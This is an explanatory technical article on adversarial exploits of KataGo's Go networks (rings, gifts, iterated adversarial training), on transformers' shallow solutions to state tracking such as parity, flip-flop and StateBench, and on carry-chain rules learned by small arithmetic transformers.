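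A network could ignore superko and still evaluate almost every position correctly, because the rule rarely affects the best move. The gift is one of the few shapes where the rule matters. The failure therefore looks like a second procedure shortcut, in which the network skips a check that is almost always unnecessary.

But that explanation is incomplete. KataGo trained under superko rules, and ordinary code gives its network an input that marks the moves superko currently forbids. This input can't help much at step 1, because the forbidden recapture is still two moves away and its point is occupied. The gift is also puzzling because it would gain nothing even if the recapture were legal, since the recapture would only restore the earlier position with Black to move. Failing to account for superko would explain why KataGo underestimates the danger of the move, but not why it chooses the move.

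Search corrects this mistake much better than it corrects mistakes about rings. The gift adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could carry out the gift attack by hand when KataGo used a single visit, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues point out that the harm from a gift always comes a small, fixed number of moves later, so a slightly deeper search finds it. With a ring, the capture can come almost any number of moves after the decisive mistake.

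After Wu included gift positions in the training data, the gift adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network. Wu also found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so training on rings had not caused the problem.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu's repairs depended on someone noticing each new kind of ring and adding it by hand. Tseng and colleagues automated this by training a defender and an adversary in turn. They began with the unrepaired KataGo and the original adversary. In each round, the defender trained until it stopped improving against the current adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved defender.

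Tseng and colleagues also used far more adversarial games than Wu did. Their defender played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. Wu wanted to keep KataGo as strong as possible in ordinary games, but Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some of that strength for safety. Their final defender lost about two-thirds of its games to the unrepaired KataGo at equal visits, although it was still far stronger than any human.

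With 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on, and it also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play badly apart from their one trick. With very little search, the defenders still lost often.

Tseng and colleagues ended the ninth and last round by training the adversary against the final defender. They also trained two new adversaries against that defender without first training them against the intermediate ones, as an outside attacker might. All three adversaries won by capturing rings.

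| Adversary | Compute, as a share of the defender's | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final adversary of the series | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| | | 65,536 | 42% |
| First new adversary | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| Second new adversary | 9% | 512 | 91% |
| | | 4,096 | 5% |

Searching more gave the defender only partial protection. The defender could nearly always beat the two new adversaries this way, which suggests real progress. But the final adversary of the series had an attack that still worked against 65,536 visits, even though it had never trained against more than 512.

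A stalled adversary also doesn't prove that the defender is safe. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found the attack that beat KataGo at high visits. Tseng and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the two new adversaries had reached a limit or would have succeeded with more training.

Over the nine rounds, the attacks changed mainly in the group that the adversary placed inside the ring. This group was very large in the second round and small in the middle rounds. Later it included a ko, a shape in which the players could keep capturing and recapturing single stones if the rules allowed it. The final adversary tended to form a small diamond. A human player could use the usual defense against all of these, which is to capture the inner group before losing the ring, but the defending program had to learn the variations largely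 one at a time.

The first new adversary got the defender to form an especially elaborate ring with several bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. A bamboo joint is normally a very safe connection, because if the opponent takes one of the two points in the gap, the owner takes the other. The adversary surrounded the ring and then threatened to cut a joint. The defender made the usual connecting move, which filled the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captured the whole ring. The defender could have escaped by capturing one of the many adversary stones that had only one liberty left.

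Connecting a threatened joint is nearly always right, but this local habit failed in these games because the defender needed to know how many liberties the whole ring had.

Repeating the process for many more rounds would take a lot of compute because finding attacks requires much more training than defending against them. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries trained for 5,114 GPU-days and the defenders for 282. The defender could learn to stop a known attack with relatively little training, but each round gave it only one more attack to learn from.

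### Replacing convolution with attention

Wu suspected that convolution causes the misjudgment. If so, a network built from attention layers should avoid it, because attention can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. All the programs known to be vulnerable were convolutional, though for the closed commercial ones this is only probable.

Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program built on a vision transformer, a transformer that takes an image or a board as a grid of patches. The network had 16 layers and used patches of two by two points. It learned only from self-play, so it could not have copied the mistake from a convolutional program. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. The game it lost was decided by the Flying Dagger, which Tseng and colleagues had not added to its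 training.

The transformer had the same weakness to rings. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, although it had trained only against a convolutional KataGo. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting, and found this attack the easiest of the new ones to carry out.

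Tseng and colleagues linked the error to the ring by editing a position. On an 11-by-11 board, they built a position that Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the original position correctly.

Tseng and colleagues' experiment shows that a network can develop the weakness without convolution, and they conclude that convolution is not the cause. The experiment doesn't rule out the other part of Wu's explanation, that the network adds up liberties without tracking which ones it has already counted, because a transformer could learn that rule too. Attention can pass information between any two stones, but the network still has to work out which stones belong to the same group, and the easiest way may be to follow the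 connections step by step.

The number of layers might also matter. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained networks, warns that one with only six blocks can't take in the whole board, so it may be unusually weak at judging very large groups and capturing races, "more than neural nets in Go already are". Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might do better. But they doubt that a few more layers would help, because their transformer failed even on small boards, where information has a shorter distance to travel.

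The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training. The transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it became stronger, and so did a small convolutional network trained for comparison. This fits the idea that these networks learn a rule for judging groups that improves their ordinary play but fails on rings. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so attention may help slightly.

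Convolution has been ruled out as a necessary cause, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side learns to exploit it. A later experiment with networks trained on human games suggests that self-play may not be necessary either.

### A network with both kinds of layer

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Tai-Lin Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with ResTNet, a hybrid network that alternates convolutional blocks, suited to local shapes, with transformer blocks, suited to the whole board. The main version has ten blocks. It starts with one convolutional block, followed by three groups of two convolutional blocks and one transformer block.

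They compared it with a network of ten convolutional blocks. To save compute, they trained both on a million games between strong human players instead of using self-play. They then tested both on 24 games in which the original adversary had trapped KataGo in a ring.

In the first test, each network predicted who would own the stones of the ring at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. A fully confident wrong answer has a squared error of 4, and an answer of 0 has a squared error of 1, so the convolutional network must have predicted the wrong owner more than half the time. The hybrid did slightly worse than a network that always answered 0. A network that was confidently wrong 27% of the time and confidently right otherwise would also have an error of about 1.07.

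In the second test, each network played the original adversary from positions with the ring already on the board, with 30 games from each of the 24 openings. The adversary succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the hybrid. This suggests that the hybrid judged many of the rings correctly.

The convolutional network had learned only from human games and still misjudged rings. Its small size and relative weakness may partly explain its high loss rate, but they would not easily explain why it so often predicted that the wrong player would own the ring. Large, endangered rings are rare in both human games and self-play, so their rarity seems a more likely cause of the errors than self-play itself.

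The hybrid's results are encouraging, but Ju and colleagues tested it only against the original adversary. Other programs that rarely lost to an old adversary have been vulnerable to a new one. The May 2024 KataGo lost 3% of games to the adversary that had beaten its predecessor, then lost most of its games to a newly trained one. The vision transformer lost only 2.5% before its adversary was retrained. The hybrid would need to be tested against an adversary trained to beat it before anyone could say it had solved the problem.

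### Ladders: supplying the answer as an input

Ju and colleagues also tested their networks on ladders, another pattern that can stretch across the whole board. A ladder begins when one player reduces an opponent's stone to its last liberty. The defender extends the stone to gain a second liberty, the attacker fills one of the two, and the sequence repeats in a diagonal zigzag. The attacker captures the whole chain if the zigzag reaches the edge of the board, but the defender usually escapes if it first runs into one of the defender's other stones.

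In a ladder, one stone in the far corner can decide the fight, even though the stones around the fight look the same with or without it. Beginners learn to follow the ladder's zigzag in their heads, but convolutional Go programs have long had trouble with it. Ladders are also much more common than large rings, and Ju and colleagues collected about 1.7 million ladder positions from human games.

To find out what their networks had learned, they froze each one and trained a small extra output to predict from its internal values whether the defender would escape. Half of the ladders in the collection ended in escape. The prediction was right 59.2% of the time with the convolutional network and 80.0% with the hybrid. Answers close to the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so the first figure may understate what the convolutional network had learned. Even so, the hybrid's transformer blocks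 clearly helped.

KataGo avoids most of this difficulty by using ordinary code to work out the ladders. In the forum thread *A new run of KataGo released*, Wu, posting as lightvector, explained that the network receives an input marking every stone the opponent can capture in a ladder. The network still has to learn how much weight to give this information, but it doesn't have to learn how ladders work.

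This repair suits ladders because nearly every move in one is forced, so a program can follow the sequence to its end and get a definite answer with little computation. Code could also detect that a group forms a ring, but this would not settle whether the ring survives. That depends on fights in which both players have real choices, and finding the right answer may require reading many lines of play. The repair has another limit, since KataGo offered the gift even though it had the superko input.

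### Why one kind of ring leads to another

In the Go Magic podcast interview, Wu said that adding examples never fully fixes the problem because capturing races vary in so many ways, even without rings. The groups can have different numbers of liberties and may share some of them, and preparatory moves and eye sizes also affect the count. The players' saying that a big eye beats a small one is useful but not always correct. A ko can change the result, and sometimes three or four groups are fighting at once.

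These features can combine in many ways. Suppose, for illustration, that a ring could have ten relevant sizes, and that the race could involve five sizes of eye, six numbers of shared liberties and four kinds of ko. That would make 1,200 combinations (10 × 5 × 6 × 4), before counting the ring's shape or the other groups nearby. A person who understands why the ring is in danger can apply the same idea to all of them, but a network that has learned a separate correction for each familiar type may fail on a combination it has not seen.

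The results of the nine rounds fit this account. The defender could beat every adversary from previous rounds but not the next one, which often differed only in the size or shape of the inner group. Programs repaired in different ways also share some failures. The final adversary of the series won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, which it had never trained against.

Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all such positions. The remaining errors will rarely matter to a player who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, but an adversary needs only one type of ring that KataGo still misjudges, and can play thousands of games to find it.

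### KataGo's move to transformers in 2026

KataGo's developers have since changed its architecture. On July 29, 2026, they released version 1.17.0, the first official version to support transformers, and described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo networks. On August 25 they uploaded the first transformers to the main training run and announced that self-play would soon switch to them. By September 15 they reported that training was going well, but that the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of problems in the training process, which they were trying to fix.

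The project's announcements don't mention circular groups, and there appears to be no published test of the new networks on such groups. AI Sensei, a service that analyzes players' games, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights" since it adopted the strongest transformer. It gives no figures, and the claim is about complicated fights in general.

The earlier experiments leave it unclear whether KataGo's new transformers share the weakness. Transformer blocks helped Ju and colleagues' network with rings, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was vulnerable. KataGo's transformers are far stronger than that one, though greater strength has not removed the weakness before. A convincing test would be to train a new adversary against one of these networks and measure the adversary's win rate as the network's visits increase.

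## Transformers that track a changing state without following it step by step

Many tasks require tracking something that keeps changing, such as the position in a chess game or the value of a variable in a program. The natural method is to apply each change in turn, but a transformer that applied one change per layer would run out of layers on a long input. Small transformers instead learn to combine many changes at once, which gives correct answers on nearly all inputs that resemble their training data. But these parallel methods often fail when inputs are longer than those in training or contain a different mix of symbols.

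### Finite-state machines and parity

A finite-state machine is an idealized device that is always in one of a limited number of states. It reads a sequence of symbols, and each symbol σₜ moves it to a new state qₜ that depends only on that symbol and the previous state:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here δ is a fixed table that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol. A program that checks whether brackets match, up to a fixed nesting depth, is a finite-state machine. So is a Rubik's Cube, whose states are its arrangements and whose symbols are the turns.

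One of the simplest examples is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The machine has two states, 0 for even and 1 for odd. It starts in state 0, switches state at every 1 and stays in the same state at every 0.

| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State after the symbol | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of 1s so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

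The string has three 1s, so the machine ends in state 1. Changing any single symbol would reverse the answer. A network that overlooks even one symbol of a random string therefore does no better than guessing.

Recurrent neural networks suit such tasks well. They read the input in order and update a fixed-size list of numbers, the hidden state, with the same function at every symbol. This update has the same form as the equation above, so a recurrent network that has learned δ exactly can handle a string of any length. The best-known design is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which was common in language processing before the transformer.

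### Replacing a hundred steps with a few

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can do the same job with far fewer layers than there are symbols. Their general method combines the changes before applying them. In parity, each symbol is an instruction, "flip" or "keep". Two flips in a row make a keep, and a flip and a keep make a flip, so any two neighboring instructions reduce to one. In the first round, each position combines its instruction with the one before it. In the next round, it combines that result with the result from two positions back, then four, and so on. Seven rounds cover 128 symbols, and doubling the length adds one round.

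A transformer can track the state of any finite-state machine without following it step by step. A table can summarize any stretch of input by giving the final state for each possible starting state, and the tables for two neighboring stretches combine into one. The number of layers therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of the input length, or O(log T) for T symbols.

Parity needs even less, because the order of the symbols doesn't matter:

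q_T = (σ₁ + … + σ_T) mod 2

An attention layer that gives every position equal weight computes the average of the symbols, which is 3/5 for the string in the table. Multiplying by the length gives the count, 3. The feedforward part of the layer, which processes each position separately, then only has to compute the remainder when the count is divided by 2. One layer is enough for any length if the feedforward part is large enough to handle every possible count.

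Transformers can also simulate many other finite-state machines with a depth that doesn't depend on the input's length. Liu and colleagues showed this using the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, by which every finite-state machine can be broken into simple components. A large class called solvable machines needs only two kinds of component: counters that wrap around, like parity, and memory cells that hold the last value written to them. A machine that tracks every possible rearrangement of five objects is not solvable. A transformer of constant depth and reasonable size could simulate it only if TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of circuits that most theorists believe are different, were the same.

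To find out whether ordinary training produces such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using strings of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 runs gave the right state at more than 99% of positions in new strings. Two layers were enough for parity, though the typical run at that depth reached only 83%. Tracking the order of five objects took 13 layers.

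Liu and colleagues call any solution a shortcut if it uses far fewer layers than the machine takes steps. Unlike a shortcut in the usual sense, such a solution can be exactly right on every string of the length it was built for, so "shallow solution" is a less confusing name. It becomes the usual kind of shortcut when the network has learned only part of it, as happened with parity.

### Unfamiliar counts

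The counting method is weakest at computing the remainder. The remainder alternates between 0 and 1 as the count goes up, and in the construction by Liu and colleagues, the network stores the answer for each count. Nothing ensures that a network that learns this way will be right about counts missing from its training data.

Liu and colleagues tested this with transformers trained on strings of 40 symbols, in which 0 and 1 were equally likely. The test strings were the same length, but the share of 1s varied from 5% to 95%. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the share moved away from one half, while an LSTM remained perfect throughout. A random string of 40 symbols has 36 or more 1s less than once in ten million times, so the transformers had probably seen few such strings, if any. When the researchers sorted the results by the number of 1s, accuracy was lower for counts that were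 less common in training.

The transformers did worse on strings with very few 1s than on strings with very many, even though low counts are common near the start of every string. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to associate low counts with early positions. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training improved accuracy at low counts considerably, which supports this explanation.

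Longer strings cause trouble for both reasons. A random string of 128 symbols has 64 ones on average, more than a 40-symbol training string can contain, and most of its positions are also new to the network. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training length. Shifting the positions during training helped but did not make the transformers reliable, as one would expect if the counts were also a problem.

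Wu attributes the Go programs' mistakes to errors in the running total itself. In parity, a network can compute the total correctly and still fail to get the right answer from it. The intended rule doesn't need the total, since it keeps only one bit from step to step.

Liu and colleagues got a transformer to follow the intended rule by having it write down the state after each symbol and read it back before the next one, and by biasing its attention toward nearby positions. It then remained accurate on longer strings and on strings with different proportions of 1s. Without the bias, writing down the states did not help with longer strings, presumably because the network could still count the 1s and ignore what it had written. This method is slower than the shallow solution because the transformer has to run once for every symbol.

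### Recalling the last written bit

Memory cells, the other component of solvable machines, look much easier for a transformer. Attention is designed to look up information elsewhere in the input, and a memory cell only requires finding the most recent write. The same five researchers examined this task a year later in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023). A flip-flop is an electronic circuit that stores one bit.

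Each string has 256 instructions, and every instruction comes with a bit. "Write" stores its bit and "ignore" does nothing. After "read", the network has to supply the last bit written. For example, after write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, the correct answer to a read is 0. Each training string started with a write and ended with a read. Of the instructions in between, 80% were "ignore", 10% were "write" and 10% were "read".

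The main transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters. Nearly all of the trained networks made no errors on 1,000 new ordinary strings, which contained 26,508 reads. The researchers then tested them on about 350,000 reads from sparse strings, in which 98% of the instructions were "ignore", and about as many from dense strings, in which 10% were.

The transformers made errors on both tests. They got most reads in the sparse strings right, but their error rate varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed, and from moment to moment within a run. An LSTM with 133,000 parameters and a twentieth of the training made no errors on either test in all 100 runs.

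Any of these test strings could have appeared in training, but many had structures that are extremely rare there. In the ordinary strings, a read late in the string has about a 1 in 38,000 chance (0.9¹⁰⁰) of coming more than 100 instructions after the last write. In the sparse strings, the chance is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). The dense strings contain about 115 writes each, compared with about 26 in an ordinary string, so the network has to pick the latest write from many more candidates.

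The long gap is a rare structural case, but the networks' errors are less systematic than those of the Go programs. They occurred at many distances from the last write, and nobody has found a simple description of the strings the networks get wrong. If the networks looked only at the last few dozen symbols, they would consistently get long gaps wrong and short gaps right, but they got some long gaps right and some short gaps wrong.

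Liu and colleagues suggest two causes that can occur together. The first is that attention spreads out over long inputs. Suppose a position with score s gets weight proportional to eˢ, the correct write scores 5, and every other position scores 0. The correct write then gets 60% of the weight among 100 positions but only 23% among 500, so irrelevant bits have more influence on the answer. The second is that attention can settle firmly on the wrong write, because the network has to rank the writes by how recent they are and small errors in its parameters can change the ranking.

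### What reduced the errors

Liu and colleagues trained more than 10,000 transformers in search of a remedy.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Training on a mix of ordinary, sparse and dense strings | Far fewer errors of both kinds; none at all in 6 of 25 runs |
| Three or ten times more ordinary training | Fewer errors on sparse strings, more on dense ones |
| Larger or smaller networks | No consistent effect |
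| Randomly deleting half of the numbers that represent each symbol | About 100 times fewer errors on sparse strings |
| Penalizing spread-out attention | About ten times fewer errors |
| Fixed codes for positions instead of learned ones | Fewer errors on dense strings, no clear benefit on sparse ones |

Training on the rare strings worked best by a wide margin, but 19 of the 25 runs still made errors. None of the other changes reliably eliminated the errors either. The penalty on spread-out attention made the networks focus on single positions, but sometimes on the wrong ones, which is consistent with the errors having more than one cause.

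A two-layer transformer can represent the exact rule for this task, so the errors come from the solution that training finds, not from a limit on what the network can compute. By contrast, a fixed-depth transformer probably cannot track the order of five objects exactly for inputs of every length.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the same weakness explains some of the reasoning errors of large language models, but they acknowledged they could not test this. In May 2023, GPT-4 followed their rules on strings of up to about 400 symbols but made mistakes on longer ones.

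### How much training the shallow solutions need

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied language models trained to follow a sequence of rearrangements. The models consistently learned one of two methods. One closely resembles the method of combining neighboring instructions. The other starts with a simpler rule, working out whether the sequence amounts to an odd or even number of swaps. This rules out half of the possible orders, and the model then uses a version of the first method to choose among the rest. So transformers can learn the logarithmic solution in practice.

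One way to try to avoid failures on longer inputs is to train on every length that will come up in use. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) examined how much data this takes. Their main task was to add a list of numbers modulo m, which is parity when m is 2. In more than 200,000 training runs, they searched for the smallest training set from which each network could learn the task.

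A six-layer transformer learning to add up to 20 numbers modulo 5 needed far fewer examples when it could write out intermediate steps. It needed about 1,700 if it read the whole list and then wrote the partial sums one after another, but about two million if it had to give each partial sum immediately as it read each number. When it writes the sums after reading the list, it can read back the previous partial sum and add one number to it, whereas giving them immediately requires it to compute every partial sum from the input in a single pass.

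When the training examples showed only the final answer, the transformer learned only the smallest versions of the task. Recurrent networks learned larger ones from far fewer examples. Unlike the transformer, they had trouble writing out the steps, because once they started writing, they had to recall the whole list from a hidden state of fixed size.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that the transformers largely learned a separate solution for each length. Training on one length did little to improve performance on another, and sometimes made it worse. In recurrent networks, training on one length improved performance on others. The networks that shared more between lengths also tended to do better on lengths beyond those in training. Training a transformer on every length is thus a possible remedy, but it requires a lot of data because each length needs its own examples.

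### Bringing recurrence back

The transformer displaced recurrent networks partly because it can process a whole training text in parallel. Newer recurrent layers can do this too. Most of the recent work uses DeltaNet or its successor, Gated DeltaNet. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) explains that DeltaNet can process text in parallel because each update is linear in the stored state.

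Early versions of DeltaNet could not reliably track even something as simple as parity, but a small change to the update strength fixes this. At each symbol, DeltaNet multiplies its stored state by I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 and β is the strength of the update. Let (1, 0) stand for "even" and (0, 1) for "odd", and take k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, both states become (½, ½), so the stored state no longer shows which one it was. With β = 2, the two entries swap, which turns "even" into "odd" and vice versa.

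The original design limited β to the range from 0 to 1. *DeltaProduct* (2025) credits Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues with showing that doubling this range lets a single layer track parity. The matrix can then have a negative eigenvalue, so the update can reverse a direction instead of only shrinking it. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) emphasizes that the update must also depend on the input, since a layer tracking parity must flip its state at a 1 and leave it unchanged at a 0. Counting modulo 3 is harder because it requires a rotation among three states, which takes two swaps. DeltaProduct makes this possible by applying several updates per symbol.

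Recurrent layers also have a weakness, since their fixed-size state can't hold every detail of a long text. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) combined recurrent layers with attention in a language model of 7 billion parameters. Three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet layers with the wider range, and the fourth is an attention layer.

Merrill and colleagues tested small versions of the hybrid design on a task taken from computer code. The network must follow a series of swaps between variables and then use one of them to look up an item in a long list. Transformers lose track of the variables as the number of swaps grows, and purely recurrent networks lose items as the list grows. The hybrid handled both the swaps and the lookup.

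The full-size model also matched the accuracy of a comparable transformer, Olmo 3, on a broad test of knowledge with 49% less training text. This doesn't show that better state tracking caused the improvement, because most questions on that test don't require it. Several other hybrid models, including Qwen 3.5, use similar recurrent layers without the wider range.

Another approach is to reuse the same transformer layers several times, with more repetitions for longer inputs. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that this extends the range of lengths a network can handle much more than enlarging an ordinary transformer does. But accuracy still approaches chance on much longer sequences.

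### Tests on current models

The most detailed comparison so far uses StateBench, a set of tests from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026). Each problem lists changes to a few variables, and the network must give their final values. The problems have four levels of difficulty. The researchers trained 275-million-parameter networks on lists of 8 to 256 changes, then tested them on lists of up to 64,000.

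| Type of change | Example | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet (wider range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a value once | x = 4, never changed | Fail on much longer lists | Correct at every length |
| Overwrite a value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Fail on much longer lists | Correct at every length |
| Add to a value | x = x + 5 | Fail on much longer lists | Correct at every length |
| Swap two variables | x and y trade values | Not fully learned even at trained lengths | Correct up to about ten times the trained length |

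Overwriting a value is essentially the flip-flop task with more variables, and adding to a value is a larger version of parity, so the results for transformers agree with the earlier experiments. Their accuracy on longer lists depended on how they represented position. With the method most language models use, they stayed accurate up to about ten times the trained length, but without explicit positions they began to fail as soon as lists exceeded that length.

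Gated DeltaNet solved the addition problems even with the original, narrower range of β, although a theorem had seemed to rule out tasks like parity. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round. In an example from the StateBench paper, the network stores multiples of 1/25, and the same update turns (9, 8)/25 into (10, 7)/25 and, because of rounding, back again. This lets the network keep track of odd and even. The example shows that such a solution exists, but not that the trained networks use it.

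It is also hard to predict from theory which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) compares two tasks that look almost identical. One is to recognize strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", and the other is to recognize strings built from "ab" and "aabb". Transformers handle longer strings much better on one task than the other, and earlier theories did not explain why.

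The StateBench researchers also tested four commercial models from autumn 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well when the problems only set or overwrote values. On additions and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). This is still a large improvement on GPT-4, which had trouble with a single bit in 2023. A model that can run code could avoid the remaining difficulty by executing the changes as a program.

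StateBench's harder problems, the additions and swaps, resemble some real code in that altering a variable partway through usually alters the final answer, so a model that misses a step will usually get the answer wrong. The researchers measured the same property in a collection of short Python functions and found that many were just as sensitive, while many others barely depended on the intermediate values. A model could therefore read much code correctly without tracking every change, and still fail on functions where each step matters.

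## Addition with long carries, and sorting

In the sum 44445 + 55555, the units column adds up to 10 and produces a carry. Every other column adds up to 9, so the carry passes through all of them and the answer is 100000. In most sums, a carry stops after a column or two. A network can therefore get nearly every sum right with a rule that computes each digit from its own column and the few columns to its right. Small transformers learn such rules.

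### How far carries travel

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column, 45 add up to 10 or more and always send a carry to the left, 45 add up to 8 or less and never do, and 10 add up to exactly 9 and send a carry only if the column receives one. A carry therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of passing through the next column, and a 1 in 10ᵏ chance of passing through the next k columns.

A carry crosses an entire five-digit sum only if the units column produces it and the other four columns pass it on. The chance of this is 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or about 1 in 22,000.

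| Columns in a row that a carry passes through | Share of random five-digit sums |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 17.4% |
| At least 2 | 1.35% |
| At least 3 | 0.09% |
| 4 | 0.0045% |

Longer sums have more places where a carry chain can start, but chains become ten times rarer with each extra column they pass through. Even at 1,000 digits, nearly two-thirds of random sums have no carry that passes through three columns in a row.

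Long chains are especially awkward for a language model, which normally writes the answer from left to right. The sum 44445 + 55554 is 99999, but 44446 + 55554 is 100000, so the model has to take the units column into account before it writes the first digit. However, distant columns rarely matter in addition, unlike distant symbols in parity, so a network that ignores them still scores well.

### A network that looks two columns to the right

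Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads (separate attention operations) to add five-digit numbers. It saw about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so it could not have memorized the answers. By checking which digits each head attended to, and by disabling heads, they worked out how it computes a digit in the middle of the answer:

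1. One head adds the two digits in the same column and drops any carry.
2. Another determines whether the next column to the right adds up to 10 or more, exactly 9, or less.
3. The last determines whether the column after that adds up to 10 or more.

The feedforward part of the layer combines these results. There are 60 combinations (10 × 3 × 2), and Quirke and Barez think the network memorized the right digit for each, though they did not test this. They confirmed the role of the head that adds the digits by disabling it, which raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7. Disabling either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

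This procedure should fail when a carry has to pass through two columns. In 45 + 55, the carry passes through one column, which the network can handle. In 445 + 555, it passes through two. The network uses only the hundreds and tens columns to work out the first digit of 1000. Both add up to 9, so it cannot detect the carry coming from the units. Quirke and Barez predicted high loss on such sums and found it, while the loss on sums like 45 + 55 was low. A second one-layer network, trained from a different random start with a different optimizer, had the same weakness.

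This is a procedure shortcut because the network uses the right digits but stops following the carry too soon. Quirke and Barez did not report how often it gave wrong answers on long chains. A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* by Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), reports that a one-layer network of this kind made 12,621 errors in a million sums. A rule that follows a carry through one column but not two would fail on 1.35% of random sums, or 13,500 in a million. If the test sums were random, long chains could account for nearly all the errors.

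One published example doesn't fit this rule exactly. The one-layer network answered 0901 to 555 + 446, but the correct answer is 1001. A rule that looks two columns to the right would give 0001, while one that looks only one column over would give 0901. But the one-column rule would fail on 17.4% of random sums, far more than the network did, so the network can't be using it in general.

### More layers and more hard examples

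Quirke and Barez had already made long carry chains more common in the training data than they would be by chance. Quirke and colleagues found that adding even more sped up training but didn't lower the final loss. Giving the single layer four or five heads didn't help either, nor did using two layers with two heads each. The smallest network that reduced the loss significantly had two layers with three heads each.

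They trained deeper networks on data in which 60% of the examples came from rare cases. To make long carries more common, they changed digits in one number so that randomly chosen columns added to 9.

| Network | Length of the numbers | Errors per million sums |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 5 digits | 12,621 |
| Two layers (13 networks) | 5 to 13 digits | 0 to 3 |
| Two layers | 14 digits | 199 |
| Two layers | 15 digits | 10 |

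The study covered 46 networks, some trained on subtraction or on both addition and subtraction, and 29 of the 46 made fewer than ten errors per million. Subtraction alone was harder to learn, and only two of the seven networks trained on it were that accurate.

The accurate networks learned a rule that can follow longer carries. It labels each column "carry", "no carry" or, if the digits add up to 9, "uncertain". To combine two neighboring columns, the rule keeps the left label, or the right one if the left is "uncertain". In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens are "uncertain" and the units are "carry", so the combined label is "carry" and the answer starts with 1. The networks can combine labels before they reach the units column, so they don't need to work from right to left.

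Quirke and colleagues found the components this rule needs in all 27 accurate networks that could add. In one five-digit network, they kept the 48 components they had identified as useful and disabled the other 104. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, but none when they kept 48 random components instead. They did not establish how the network selects the column that decides a carry.

The need for a second layer fits an earlier study of two-layer networks. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found that the first layer mostly added digits in the same column, while the second computed where carries were needed and applied them.

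The low error rates are weaker evidence about long carries when the numbers have more digits. In a million random sums of two five-digit numbers, a carry crosses every column in about 45, so a perfect score is good evidence that the network can handle such carries. A million random sums of two 13-digit numbers usually include no carry that passes through more than six columns. The networks can solve some sums with longer chains, such as 555555555 + 444444448, but random tests contain too few of these to tell us much about how often the networks fail on them.

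### Partial rules in language models

Language models learn arithmetic mostly from ordinary text rather than from generated sums. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models, including two versions of Llama 3, answer short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 feedforward neurons in each later layer, or about 1.5% of the neurons in that layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

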